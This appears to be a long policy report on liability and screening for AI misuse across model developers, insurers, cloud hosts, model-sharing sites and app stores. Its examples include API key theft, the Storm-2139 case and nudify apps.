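An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of property or data that wasn't used for work. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causation that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

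The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim. A family in Germany could therefore sue the supplier of a toy's AI model if the model was defective, without showing that the supplier worked as closely with the toymaker as Google allegedly did with Character.AI. The supplier could still try to recover its losses from the toymaker.

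Supporters of the directive argue that people hurt by software deserve the same protection as people hurt by a faulty appliance, and that victims can't be expected to explain what went wrong inside a complex system. Software companies objected that the presumptions could make them pay for harm they hadn't caused, and that this would be especially hard on small firms.

The directive will do little about fraud, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. Companies may argue that a chatbot's answers are information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held under the old rules that harmful health advice in a newspaper didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A claimant would probably reply that the defect lies in the chatbot's software rather than in a particular answer, and national courts will have to decide.

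### American proposals

In autumn 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when someone misuses the models. They argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks and other harms, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The proposals have not become law.

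By contrast, Tran explains, the White House's March policy framework recommended stopping states from making developers pay when other people break the law with their models. The White House argued that differing state rules would hurt American competitiveness. There is also a long-standing principle that companies aren't generally responsible for what people do with lawful products. The framework would let states keep enforcing consumer and child-protection laws, but it can't override state liability rules unless Congress acts.

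Under such a law, a claim about a chatbot's design, like Garcia's, might survive, while the alleged stalking victim's might not. Tran points out that the boundary is unclear because both the design and the user's messages shape a chatbot's reply. The framework would also remove liability where Hua and Spier's model most supports it, when the wrongdoer can't pay.

OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on an Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, and must have published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported this approach as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping the technology widely available. Anthropic argued that companies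 should be accountable as well as transparent. It announced its opposition in April 2026, while the bill was still before the legislature.

Such a bill would matter more for disasters that a large developer could afford to pay for than for the worst ones, where no company could pay for most of the harm. If a provider faces a one in 1,000 chance each year of having to pay $5 billion, full liability gives it a reason to spend up to $5 million a year on removing that risk. The bill would take away most of that reason, as long as the provider published its reports and wasn't reckless.

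### What insurers exclude and check

Insurance can move the loss again, from the company to its insurer. The company then keeps its incentive to be careful only if the insurer checks its safeguards. Many insurers have started by avoiding the risk instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' and professionals' mistakes. An exclusion leaves the loss with the business that bought the policy, so that business has a reason to be careful if it can pay.

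Other insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured against AI models performing badly since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its insurance to a standard that requires independent testing for problems such as data leaks and harmful output. These checks are much more useful for catching tools that fail the business using them, such as a travel agency's chatbot that invents a refund policy, than for stopping customers who use a working model for a scam.

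The largest developers are especially hard to insure. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in insurance for new AI risks, far less than it might owe if many of the suits against it succeeded.

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, suggests that insurers can get customers to take better precautions, but often only after the insurers lose money. For years, many insurers asked customers to fill in a short questionnaire and did little to verify the answers. Ransomware claims then rose sharply, and by late 2021 American cyber premiums had more than doubled from a year earlier. Many insurers began to insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's policy, saying the manufacturer had misstated its use of multi-factor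 authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

An insurer can easily check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication. No single precaution against AI misuse is as simple to check, although an insurer could ask an API provider how it verifies customers and how quickly it closes abusive accounts. But the insurer would have little reason to ask about fraud while the provider rarely has to pay for it.

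## Cloud hosts and sites that share AI models

An insurer can ask an AI developer how it checks its customers, but many people use a model without becoming the developer's customer. Some reach it through a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Others download the model and run it on their own or rented computers. A host may be the only company that can screen these users.

Cloud hosts rent out machines with AI chips, and customers run whatever software they like on them. They also resell models through managed APIs, where the host runs the model and the customer only sends requests. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub store model files for people to download.

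| Service | What the host can see | What it earns | What it can lose directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented machines | Who pays, which machines they use and for how long | Rent | Unpaid rent |
| Managed model API | Requests and replies | A fee for each request | Unpaid fees |
| File hosting | The file, its description and the number of downloads | Nothing from most downloads; subscriptions from some users | Storage and bandwidth |

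None of these hosts normally pays the victim when a customer commits fraud or makes a fake sexual image. But clouds do lose money when customers don't pay them, which allows a comparison within a single company. Suppose somebody uses $10,000 of chip time that costs the cloud $6,000 to supply (the figures are invented):

| What happens | Cloud's gain or loss |
| --- | --- |
| The customer pays and harms nobody | +$4,000 |
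| The customer pays and cheats strangers out of $500,000 | +$4,000 |
| The customer pays with a stolen card, and the cloud has to return the money | −$6,000 |
| A thief uses an honest customer's account, and that customer pays | +$4,000 |
| A thief uses an honest customer's account, and the cloud cancels the bill | −$6,000 |

If their own losses drive screening, cloud hosts should work hard to block payments with stolen cards and much less hard to stop customers from defrauding third parties. Their effort against hijacked accounts should depend on whether the host or the account owner pays for the hijacker's usage.

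Cloud hosts generally limit how much a new customer can use and raise the limit as the customer pays its bills. This protects the hosts against stolen cards and unpaid bills. It does little to protect scam victims, because a model can write thousands of scam emails for a few dollars.

### Who pays for a hijacked account

Software usually identifies itself to a model API with a key, which works like a long password. Anyone who copies the key can use the account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent charges of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports cases in which charges passed $100,000 in a day.

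By default, the customer owes this money. Amazon's cloud agreement makes customers responsible for activity on their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless Amazon caused it by breaching the agreement. Tom's Hardware reported on a small company whose stolen Google key was used to run up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours. The company said the charges would bankrupt it. A Google representative indicated that they would probably stand, citing the "shared responsibility model", under which customers must secure their own accounts. By contrast, American law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card use to $50, so card issuers have a much stronger reason to catch thieves quickly.

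Google later refunded two other customers, but only after a news site published their complaints, according to *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026). Google kept its policy of automatically raising customers' spending limits. That policy helps a start-up whose product suddenly becomes popular, but it also lets a thief run up a larger bill. A company that had to absorb every fraudulent charge would probably raise limits more cautiously.

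Google has made some changes that protect customers. In March 2026 it first let developers cap their monthly Gemini API spending, which OpenAI had allowed much earlier, according to PPC Land (2026). In June it stopped accepting keys that weren't restricted to particular services. Google made these changes after many customers had complained, and there is no sign that it had become liable for the bills.

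Bearing the loss doesn't guarantee that a company will monitor for misuse, though. In March 2026 thieves stole an API key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and used $600,000 of credits. It took weeks for anyone to notice. METR wasn't paying for the credits, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, so the cost presumably fell on whoever had supplied them.

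A customer can also owe money because of somebody else's poor security. Attackers broke into the cloud host Railway and stole its customers' keys to AI services, which led to about $740,000 of unauthorised use, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. The AI companies would normally bill the owners of the keys, who may have had no way to prevent the theft.

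### Google's promise on cryptocurrency mining

Google does accept the loss from one kind of hijacking. Thieves often use stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, which takes a lot of computing power. Under Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, customers can recover up to $1 million a year in credits if Google fails to detect an attack on their rented machines and warn them. To qualify, they must subscribe to a higher tier of Google's security product, follow its security advice and claim within 30 days of the attack starting.

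Like Microsoft's copyright promise, this one has conditions, and customers who neglect their own security lose the cover. It applies only to rented machines, so it wouldn't have helped the company with the $82,314 Gemini bill.

When Google announced the programme in 2023, it said it was confident in its product's existing ability to detect mining (Weiss, 2023). So the promise can't have caused Google to build the detection, although it gives Google a reason to maintain it. GitHub's copyright filter also existed before the promise to pay.

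The programme also shows that a host can look inside rented machines. SecurityWeek reported that Google's product detects mining by scanning the machines' memory. But the customer asks for this scanning and benefits from it, whereas a scammer would not buy a product that looked for scams. Mining software is also much easier to recognise than a scam.

### Storm-2139

One theft from Microsoft's customers also harmed third parties. In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that somebody was using customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI Service to make prohibited content. It investigated and found that the keys were stolen, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). Microsoft alleges that the thieves made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

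Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139. Some members made tools to bypass the service's safeguards, others sold access, and users made the images. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court let it seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer members for criminal prosecution.

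To sue under the main federal hacking law, Microsoft had to allege a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. It counted the value of the stolen service and the months its staff and lawyers had spent on the case. It also sued three users who had apparently made no prohibited images, because they too had used the service without permission. If the same people had opened and paid for their own accounts, Microsoft could have closed the accounts, but the hacking claim would have been much harder to bring.

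Microsoft therefore had stronger legal options against people who stole from it than against paying customers who harmed others. But it found the theft through its monitoring for prohibited images, so the case doesn't show that it cared only about its own losses.

Suing can also reduce how much screening a company has to do. In December 2023 Microsoft took legal action against Storm-1152, a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts, and seized its websites. Sign-up traffic immediately fell by about 60%. Microsoft says this closely matched the share of sign-ups it had been identifying as abusive, so the group seems to have been behind most of the abusive sign-ups.

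### How clouds monitor the models they run

Amazon Bedrock is a managed service that offers models from many companies. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described fully automatic checks. AWS did not store requests or replies, and its staff did not read them. By November, AWS was keeping all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff could review whatever the software flagged.

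The table compares AWS's November rules with those in Microsoft's and Google Cloud's documentation. Google's service was formerly called Vertex AI.

| Cloud | Usual monitoring | Stricter monitoring | Main exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | Automatic checks; keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days | Keeps all Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days | Some business customers, in the case of Claude only until the end of 2026 |
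| Microsoft | Automatic checks; software, and sometimes staff, review samples of suspicious traffic | Can require human review after severe or repeated abuse | Approved customers avoid storage and human review |
| Google | May keep flagged requests for up to 90 days, and staff may read them | Keeps all traffic to Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and newer OpenAI models for up to 30 days | Customers with a master agreement avoid the usual logging; some can avoid the stricter kind if the developer approves |

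AWS's liability did not obviously change between April and November, but the models it sold did, and the strictest rules apply to some of the most capable ones. Pressure from the models' developers explains part of this. Google's customers must agree to share their Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic with Anthropic, which Google says is Anthropic's requirement. A cloud that refused such terms could lose the right to sell the model, so developers have the same kind of power over clouds that card networks have over acquirers.

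Anthropic hasn't imposed the same arrangement on every cloud host, however. AWS stores the records itself and doesn't share them with Anthropic. That protects customers' privacy, but if someone abused the same model through several clouds, no single company could easily see the whole pattern.

The exceptions suggest that bargaining power matters too. Customers with master agreements tend to be large companies, which are easier to identify and probably less likely to be criminals. They are also the customers Google would least like to lose. Microsoft keeps a useful safeguard because its software can still check an exempt customer's requests as they arrive. If the software finds signs of severe abuse, Microsoft can ask the customer to accept human review or risk losing access.

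AWS also checks images for child sexual abuse, and may report what it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. American law requires online services to report such material once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. AWS therefore does more than the law requires, even though it would rarely have to pay for the harm.

### Customers who run their own models

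A customer can avoid all this monitoring by renting a machine and installing a downloaded model on it. The cloud provider can then normally see how heavily the chip is used and how much the customer is charged, but not the requests sent to the model.

Microsoft describes models as ordinary software running on rented machines. It assumes that any such software might attack Azure, and its defences protect Microsoft and its other customers against such attacks. They don't detect whether the software is writing a scam email to somebody outside Azure.

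AWS monitors some customised models more closely. Its Nova Forge service lets customers build their own versions of Amazon's Nova models, which they can run on AWS's SageMaker service. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, AWS may run software that looks for harmful requests and replies, and can suspend customers who don't respond to its questions. AWS can build these checks into the service because it supplies both the original model and the software that runs it. Doing this would be much harder for any model a customer installed on a bare machine.

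Many customers with confidential records would also leave a cloud that inspected their work. Privacy concerns and technical difficulty, as well as a lack of liability, therefore help explain why cloud hosts don't monitor more.

Cloud hosts can detect some kinds of use from billing records without reading any requests. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that clouds already measure chip hours and energy use because they charge for them. Training a large model on 10,000 chips for 30 days takes 7.2 million chip hours, which is easy to notice. A scammer who uses one chip for a day takes only 24, which looks the same as the usage of each of thousands of honest customers.

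### Checking foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It wanted to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Providers would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and find out who ultimately owned the account. Foreign resellers would have to do the same.

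The proposal also required cloud hosts to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could limit the service that hosts gave to particular countries or people. It could also exempt a host from the identity checks if the host's programme for detecting and preventing abuse was good enough.

Trade groups for cloud and internet companies objected that the proposal covered too many kinds of service, would be expensive for small hosts and would drive foreign customers to competitors abroad. Curl and Rozenshtein also raise the last concern, and add that detailed monitoring could expose trade secrets and that officials could abuse the power to cut companies off. But they also note that the largest cloud providers are American and can end a customer's access immediately.

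The identity checks would have done little against Storm-2139. Several of the stolen keys belonged to companies in the United States, so Microsoft would have seen an American customer with a genuine identity. The checks work better against criminals who open their own accounts, but they would also give those criminals more reason to steal somebody else's.

Commerce had not finalized the rule by March 2026, when Curl and Rozenshtein described the status of customer checks as "in flux". The identity checks are based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021. The duty to report AI training has a much weaker basis, because it came from a 2023 order by President Biden that Trump cancelled in January 2025.

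Export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips in another country. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 and sent to the Senate, would let the Commerce Department require a licence for such rentals. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Egan and Heim, who argued in 2025 that America should rent chips to Chinese firms because a cloud provider keeps more control than a seller over how the firms use them.

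A rule of this kind could make cloud hosts screen for a harm that doesn't hurt them financially. Without the threat of a government penalty, a cloud host profits from serving a Chinese military contractor that pays its bills.

### Hugging Face and GitHub

Hugging Face had no policy for widely criticised models when it first had to decide what to do about one. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, describe how Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from an extremist section of the forum 4chan. In 2022 he let it post there over 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name GPT-4chan.

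Hugging Face's chief executive disliked the model but at first offered to keep hosting the file if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors run the model on the site. The company's staff then decided to block access completely.

No court had ordered Hugging Face to pay anyone, and the download was free. It most likely acted because of criticism from other researchers. These researchers were also its users, so they had more influence over it than victims of harassment elsewhere would have had.

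Gorwa and Veale explain that models are harder to moderate than videos or posts. A model can contain harmful material memorised in training, but it is also a tool that one person can use to harass people and another can use to study how to detect harassment. They found that sites that share models operated without clear legal guidance, because neither the main laws on platforms nor those on AI quite fitted them.

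Hugging Face has since adopted a content policy that bans sexual material made without the consent of the people it shows. The policy is hard to apply to a model that reproduces an actress's face, because the file isn't a sexual image and can also make ordinary portraits. After Civitai lost its card processing and banned models of real people in 2025, users moved many of those models to other sites. In July, 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of them. Hugging Face depended less than Civitai on card payments for adult images.

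GitHub has long dealt with similar problems in ordinary software. In March 2021 it removed code that showed how to attack Microsoft's Exchange email servers. Some security researchers suspected GitHub of protecting Microsoft, which owns it. GitHub said that criminals were already exploiting the flaw. This was true, and it would be a good reason to remove the code whoever made the software. Three months later GitHub clarified that researchers could post such code, but that nobody could use the site to support an attack in progress.

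In 2024 GitHub also banned projects designed to make intimate images without consent. The ban depends on what a project is for, so it may allow a general face-swapping tool but not an identical one advertised for fake pornography. A developer can sometimes get around the ban by changing the project's description.

### Why removal has limited effect

A cloud host can immediately cut off a customer's use of its models by closing the account. But after Hugging Face deletes a file, people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can upload them elsewhere. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and no company sees what they ask it to do.

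Cloud hosts have more opportunity to screen users of large models than users of small ones. A model with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) takes up about four gigabytes in compressed form and can run on a good laptop. A model with a trillion parameters may need about 1,000 gigabytes, or 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent those chips, so a cloud host could still check their identity and payment. But small models keep improving, and hosts can't screen for misuse on someone's own laptop.

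Downloadable models also reduce the benefit of screening a managed API's customers. In the numerical example for Hua and Spier's model, blocking a harmful customer saved society 20 on average, and it was best to block half of them. If half of the blocked customers would switch to a downloaded model and do just as much harm with it, each block would save only 10 on average, and it would be best to block a third of harmful customers.

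A provider that pays 800 for each harm would still block half, because it owes nothing for what blocked customers do with another model. Lawmakers would have to reduce its liability to 600 per harm to get the best result. If the downloaded model is less useful to criminals, fewer of them can do the same harm elsewhere, so screening is most valuable for models with abilities that no downloadable model has. AWS and Google now monitor some of those models most closely, but the extra value of screening them lasts only until somebody releases an equally capable model for download.

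## App stores and harmful AI apps

Running a downloaded model takes some skill, so most people who want an AI tool get an app instead. On an iPhone, the app usually has to come from Apple's App Store, although Apple allows other marketplaces in the European Union and Japan. Outside China, most Android users get apps from Google's Play Store, though they can install them from other sources.

Both stores are fee-only intermediaries. The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* reports that they take a commission of up to 30% on in-app purchases such as subscriptions. Apple charges many small developers half that rate. Both stores also sell ads in their search results.

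App stores have more control than most companies that only collect a fee, because they see an app before the public does. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app and Apple scans each one for malware. The rules ban pornography and content that is "just plain creepy". An app that lets users post material must filter it, respond to complaints and be able to block abusive users. Developers may not hide features from reviewers, and Apple expels developers who try to trick the review process.

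Apple's reviewers have about 13 minutes to check each app, or some 37 apps in an eight-hour day, according to figures cited by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators*. Michael Veale, a technology law professor who also studied model-sharing sites, told him that reviewers' pay depends on "getting apps in the door and keeping developers happy".

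### Apps that undress people

A "nudify" app turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude image or video. Apple's and Google's app stores both ban such apps, and Google's ban covers apps presented as pranks. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of big technology companies, searched for them three times in 2026. Its testers uploaded AI-generated photos of women who don't exist and asked each app to undress them, or to put a clothed woman's face on a naked body. *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) report the second and third rounds.

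| Published | Where the testers looked | Apps found | Downloads | The apps' revenue | Removed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Searches for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", plus a list from CNBC | 47 at Apple, 55 at Google | 705 million | $117 million | 28 by Apple, 31 by Google |
| April | Top ten results for seven terms | 18 of 46 at Apple, 20 of 49 at Google | 483 million | $122 million | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google |
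| October | First 15 results for 14 terms, using accounts for a 13-year-old | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | Some in each store |

The group itself counted 27 removals by Apple in January, one fewer than Apple did.

The October search was much wider, so the rising totals don't show that the problem grew. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) points out that the group also counts apps that go no further than putting a woman in a bikini or lingerie. The January list had 64 different apps (38 were in both stores), with average revenue of about $1.8 million. The October average was about $29 million, so that list must include some very popular photo and video editors whose customers were mostly paying for something else.

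The $3.9 billion was the apps' revenue, and Apple and Google would have received only their commission on it. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) wrongly says the two companies made the full amount themselves. For the apps on the January list, a 30% commission would come to about $35 million over the apps' lifetimes, shared between the two stores, which is less than Apple's revenue in an hour.

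The stores therefore probably did not keep these apps for the money. A simpler explanation is that the stores, like the platform with no liability in Hua and Spier's model, had little reason to look for such apps.

Many of the apps were easy to find. In January the testers typed "nudify" into Apple's search box, and the first result was an advertisement for Collart, an app whose Android version would undress a woman on request. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*, a team from Cornell and Georgetown manually tested 155 "face swap" apps, which paste one person's face onto another's body, and could make nonconsensual nude images on 109. Another 16 refused only some of the attempts.

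Other apps are harder to catch. Some put the harmful feature behind a paywall. Others add it in an update after passing review, as Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) describes. If an app makes its images on the developer's own server, the developer may be able to turn the feature on without an update. A longer first review wouldn't catch a feature turned on afterward, so the store would have to test the app again.

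Most known removals followed outside complaints. In July 2026 San Francisco sent cease-and-desist letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Apple then removed several (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026).

In October, Apple changed its rules three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the third report. Apps with user content must now prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. Under a new rule, 2.5.19, Apple can expel developers who add a nudify feature to an app after approval (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). Apple's rules already banned hidden features and pornography, so the change mostly makes the ban more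 explicit.

The pressure had some effect. By October both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". Collart and two other apps that had produced nudity in January refused to do so when the group retested them for its April report, although they still made bikini pictures. Removing an app has a limited effect, because apps that the stores had removed still worked on the test phones that already had them.

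### Grok in the app stores

When Grok began generating images on X that undressed real people, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove both the X and Grok apps. Neither company did, but Apple had privately concluded that both apps broke its rules, according to a letter it later sent to senators. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes the letter, which NBC News obtained. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. It rejected an update to Grok and warned that it could remove the app. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple approved a second submission.

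Apple pressed xAI, but no payment company is known to have done so, and Google is not known to have made a similar threat. It is hard to tell how much Apple's warning contributed to the changes in Grok, because regulators in several countries were also investigating.

Apple had a financial reason to act even though it owed Grok's victims nothing. It defends its control over iPhone apps, which lets it collect a commission, partly by arguing that its store is safer than downloading apps directly. In their January letter, the senators warned that inaction would undermine that claim in court (Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). But a secret threat does little for a company's public reputation. Apple may have wanted to avoid a public fight with Musk while still being able to tell senators that it had done something.

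The senators also contrasted the stores' treatment of Grok with their quick removal of other apps. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, at the Justice Department's request. Political pressure can evidently make a fee-only store act quickly, whether or not the app has harmed anyone.

In the April tests, Grok's own app refused to undress women, but Uncensored AI, another app in Apple's store, did it. xAI had supplied the model and Apple had reviewed the app, yet its developer in Tokyo learned what it could do from a watchdog group. He said he'd had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened the settings.

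### The casino-app lawsuits

A group of lawsuits in California could make app stores liable for some harmful apps. The plaintiffs spent money on virtual chips in casino-style games, which they say are illegal gambling under state laws. They are suing Apple, Google and Meta for processing the payments and keeping a share.

The companies say Section 230 protects them as publishers of the games. The plaintiffs argue that taking payment for illegal gambling is a separate act from publishing a game. On this view, a store could obey the law by refusing to sell the chips and still list the game.

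Apple (2026) argues in its appeal brief that the alleged duty amounts to a duty not to distribute particular content for pay. If the chips are part of the game's content, deciding whether to sell them is a publisher's decision. Google (2026) adds that its payment system is a neutral tool, and warns of "sweeping liability" for publishers. MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Can't Shake Suit Over Casino Apps* reports that the companies had argued earlier that they handle every payment the same way, whatever the app sells.

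That argument lets a company that earns only fees use its indifference to what its customers sell as a legal defence. Charging subscribers a flat fee helped Cox in a similar way.

The companies also say that the plaintiffs' theory would require them to monitor every app whose payments they process. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) argues that helping creators get paid is part of publishing their work. The *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supports the plaintiffs' distinction between publishing and handling money.

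The case has already been once to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, which declined to decide whether Section 230 applied. It sent the case back to the trial judge, Edward Davila, and told him to consider each of more than 120 claims separately. In 2025 Davila rejected the companies' main Section 230 argument, dismissed some claims under particular states' laws, and let the companies appeal immediately (Pakistan Today's *Apple, Google, Meta must face lawsuits over casino-style gambling apps*). Apple and Google filed their opening briefs in April 2026, and the Ninth Circuit has not ruled yet. No court has decided in these cases that the games are illegal or that the stores must pay.

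### How a loss might change app review

A victory for the casino plaintiffs wouldn't automatically help the victims of nudify apps. The casino plaintiffs are the stores' own customers and have receipts. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself usually doesn't know which app made it, and she would also need a law that made the store's part in the sale unlawful. But a ruling for the casino plaintiffs could remove an obstacle to such a law, because a store could no longer argue that handling the payment counts as publishing.

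Small amounts of liability could make these apps unprofitable for the stores. Collart had about 7 million downloads and $2 million in revenue in January, so a 30% commission would be $600,000. WonderSnap, another app that undressed women, had about half a million downloads and $50,000 in revenue, which would give the stores $15,000. If a court made the store pay $20,000 to each victim who won a claim, and one download in 200,000 led to a successful claim, Collart would cost the stores about $700,000 and WonderSnap about $50,000, more than the commission from each app.

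An extra hour of testing might cost $100. The stores could easily afford that for every AI image app several times a year, and liability would give them a reason to do it.

App stores might also take the cheaper option of banning a whole category of apps, as Craigslist did when it closed its personal ads. A store could ban all face-swap apps, including the 30 or so in the Cornell and Georgetown test that apparently refused every attempt at misuse. It would be less likely to ban a popular general photo editor, which earns much more, and could insist on better filters instead, as Apple did with Grok.

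Making the developers pay is unlikely to work nearly as well. The developers of the apps in the three reports gave addresses in China, Pakistan, Vietnam, Armenia and elsewhere, and some of their email addresses didn't work. A victim may find that the store is the only company she can realistically sue, as Angela Bolger did after her laptop battery exploded.

### Laws that make stores check ages

Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed App Store Accountability Acts in 2025, giving the stores a direct duty to screen. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* explains that a store must verify each account holder's age and get a parent's consent for minors. The store then sends each app a signal giving the user's age band and whether a parent has agreed.

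The Texas law was due to take effect first, on 1 January 2026, but a federal judge blocked it on 23 December 2025, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. He compared it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission before a child could enter or buy a book (Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas App Store Accountability Act Enjoined*). On 28 May 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, suspended his order while it considered the state's appeal. The law took effect immediately, and Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026) advised companies to resume the compliance work that many had set aside. In June, opponents asked the Supreme Court to reinstate the judge's order (*Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur*, 2026).

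Supporters of these laws want a single point of enforcement, because children can more easily get around separate checks in many apps. They add that the stores already decide which apps and payment systems to allow. Veale told Stokel-Walker that making every app verify ages would create a jumble of systems and cost a lot unless the tools became cheaper. But he doubts that the stores' reviews are suited to protecting children. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry coalition, objects to age verification anywhere because it usually requires collecting private information from adults as well as children.

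Liability explains part of the argument over who should check users' ages. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children and the internet at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that platforms have tried to pass the job to device makers because they don't want to be legally responsible or to put off new users. The state laws still leave apps with some responsibility. A developer that receives a signal that a user is 14 will find it harder to claim later that it thought the user was an adult.

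Age checks would have done little about the apps in the October report. Apple and Google already knew the test accounts belonged to a 13-year-old. The accounts could still get the apps because both stores base age ratings on what developers tell them, and many developers had described their apps as suitable for children. DreamFace, which would make a topless video of a clothed woman in the January test, was rated 9+ in Apple's store. A parent who relied on that rating might well have approved it.

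The laws also protect the app's user, but the main victim of a nudify app is the person in the picture. An adult can pass the age check and then use the app to make a fake nude image of a colleague.

### Apps that avoid the commission

App stores themselves lose money when an app takes payments without giving them their share. Epic Games hid its own payment system from Apple's reviewers in an update to *Fortnite*, then switched it on in August 2020, after they had approved the update. Apple and Google both removed the game the same day. Some nudify apps also hide features from reviewers and switch them on after approval.

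By contrast, Grok stayed in both stores throughout January 2026, even after Apple decided that it broke the rules. This difference is what we would expect if companies act fastest when the losses are their own. The earlier removal also shows that a store can take down an extremely popular app within hours.

However, the two cases differ in other ways. Epic broke the rules deliberately, announced it and refused to back down, so Apple had nothing to investigate and little to negotiate. xAI was changing its product, and Apple could hope that rejecting one more update would get the problem fixed. Comparing Epic with smaller nudify apps is even less fair, because a store has to find those apps first. Nobody outside the stores knows how many apps quietly avoid the commission for months.

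More recently, in April 2026, Apple briefly pulled Cal AI, a calorie-counting app, for breaking Apple's purchasing rules and using a deceptive billing design, according to a MacRumors item republished by rtenews. Apple had reason to act on both counts, because enforcing the purchasing rules protects its commission and deceptive billing cheats the app's users.
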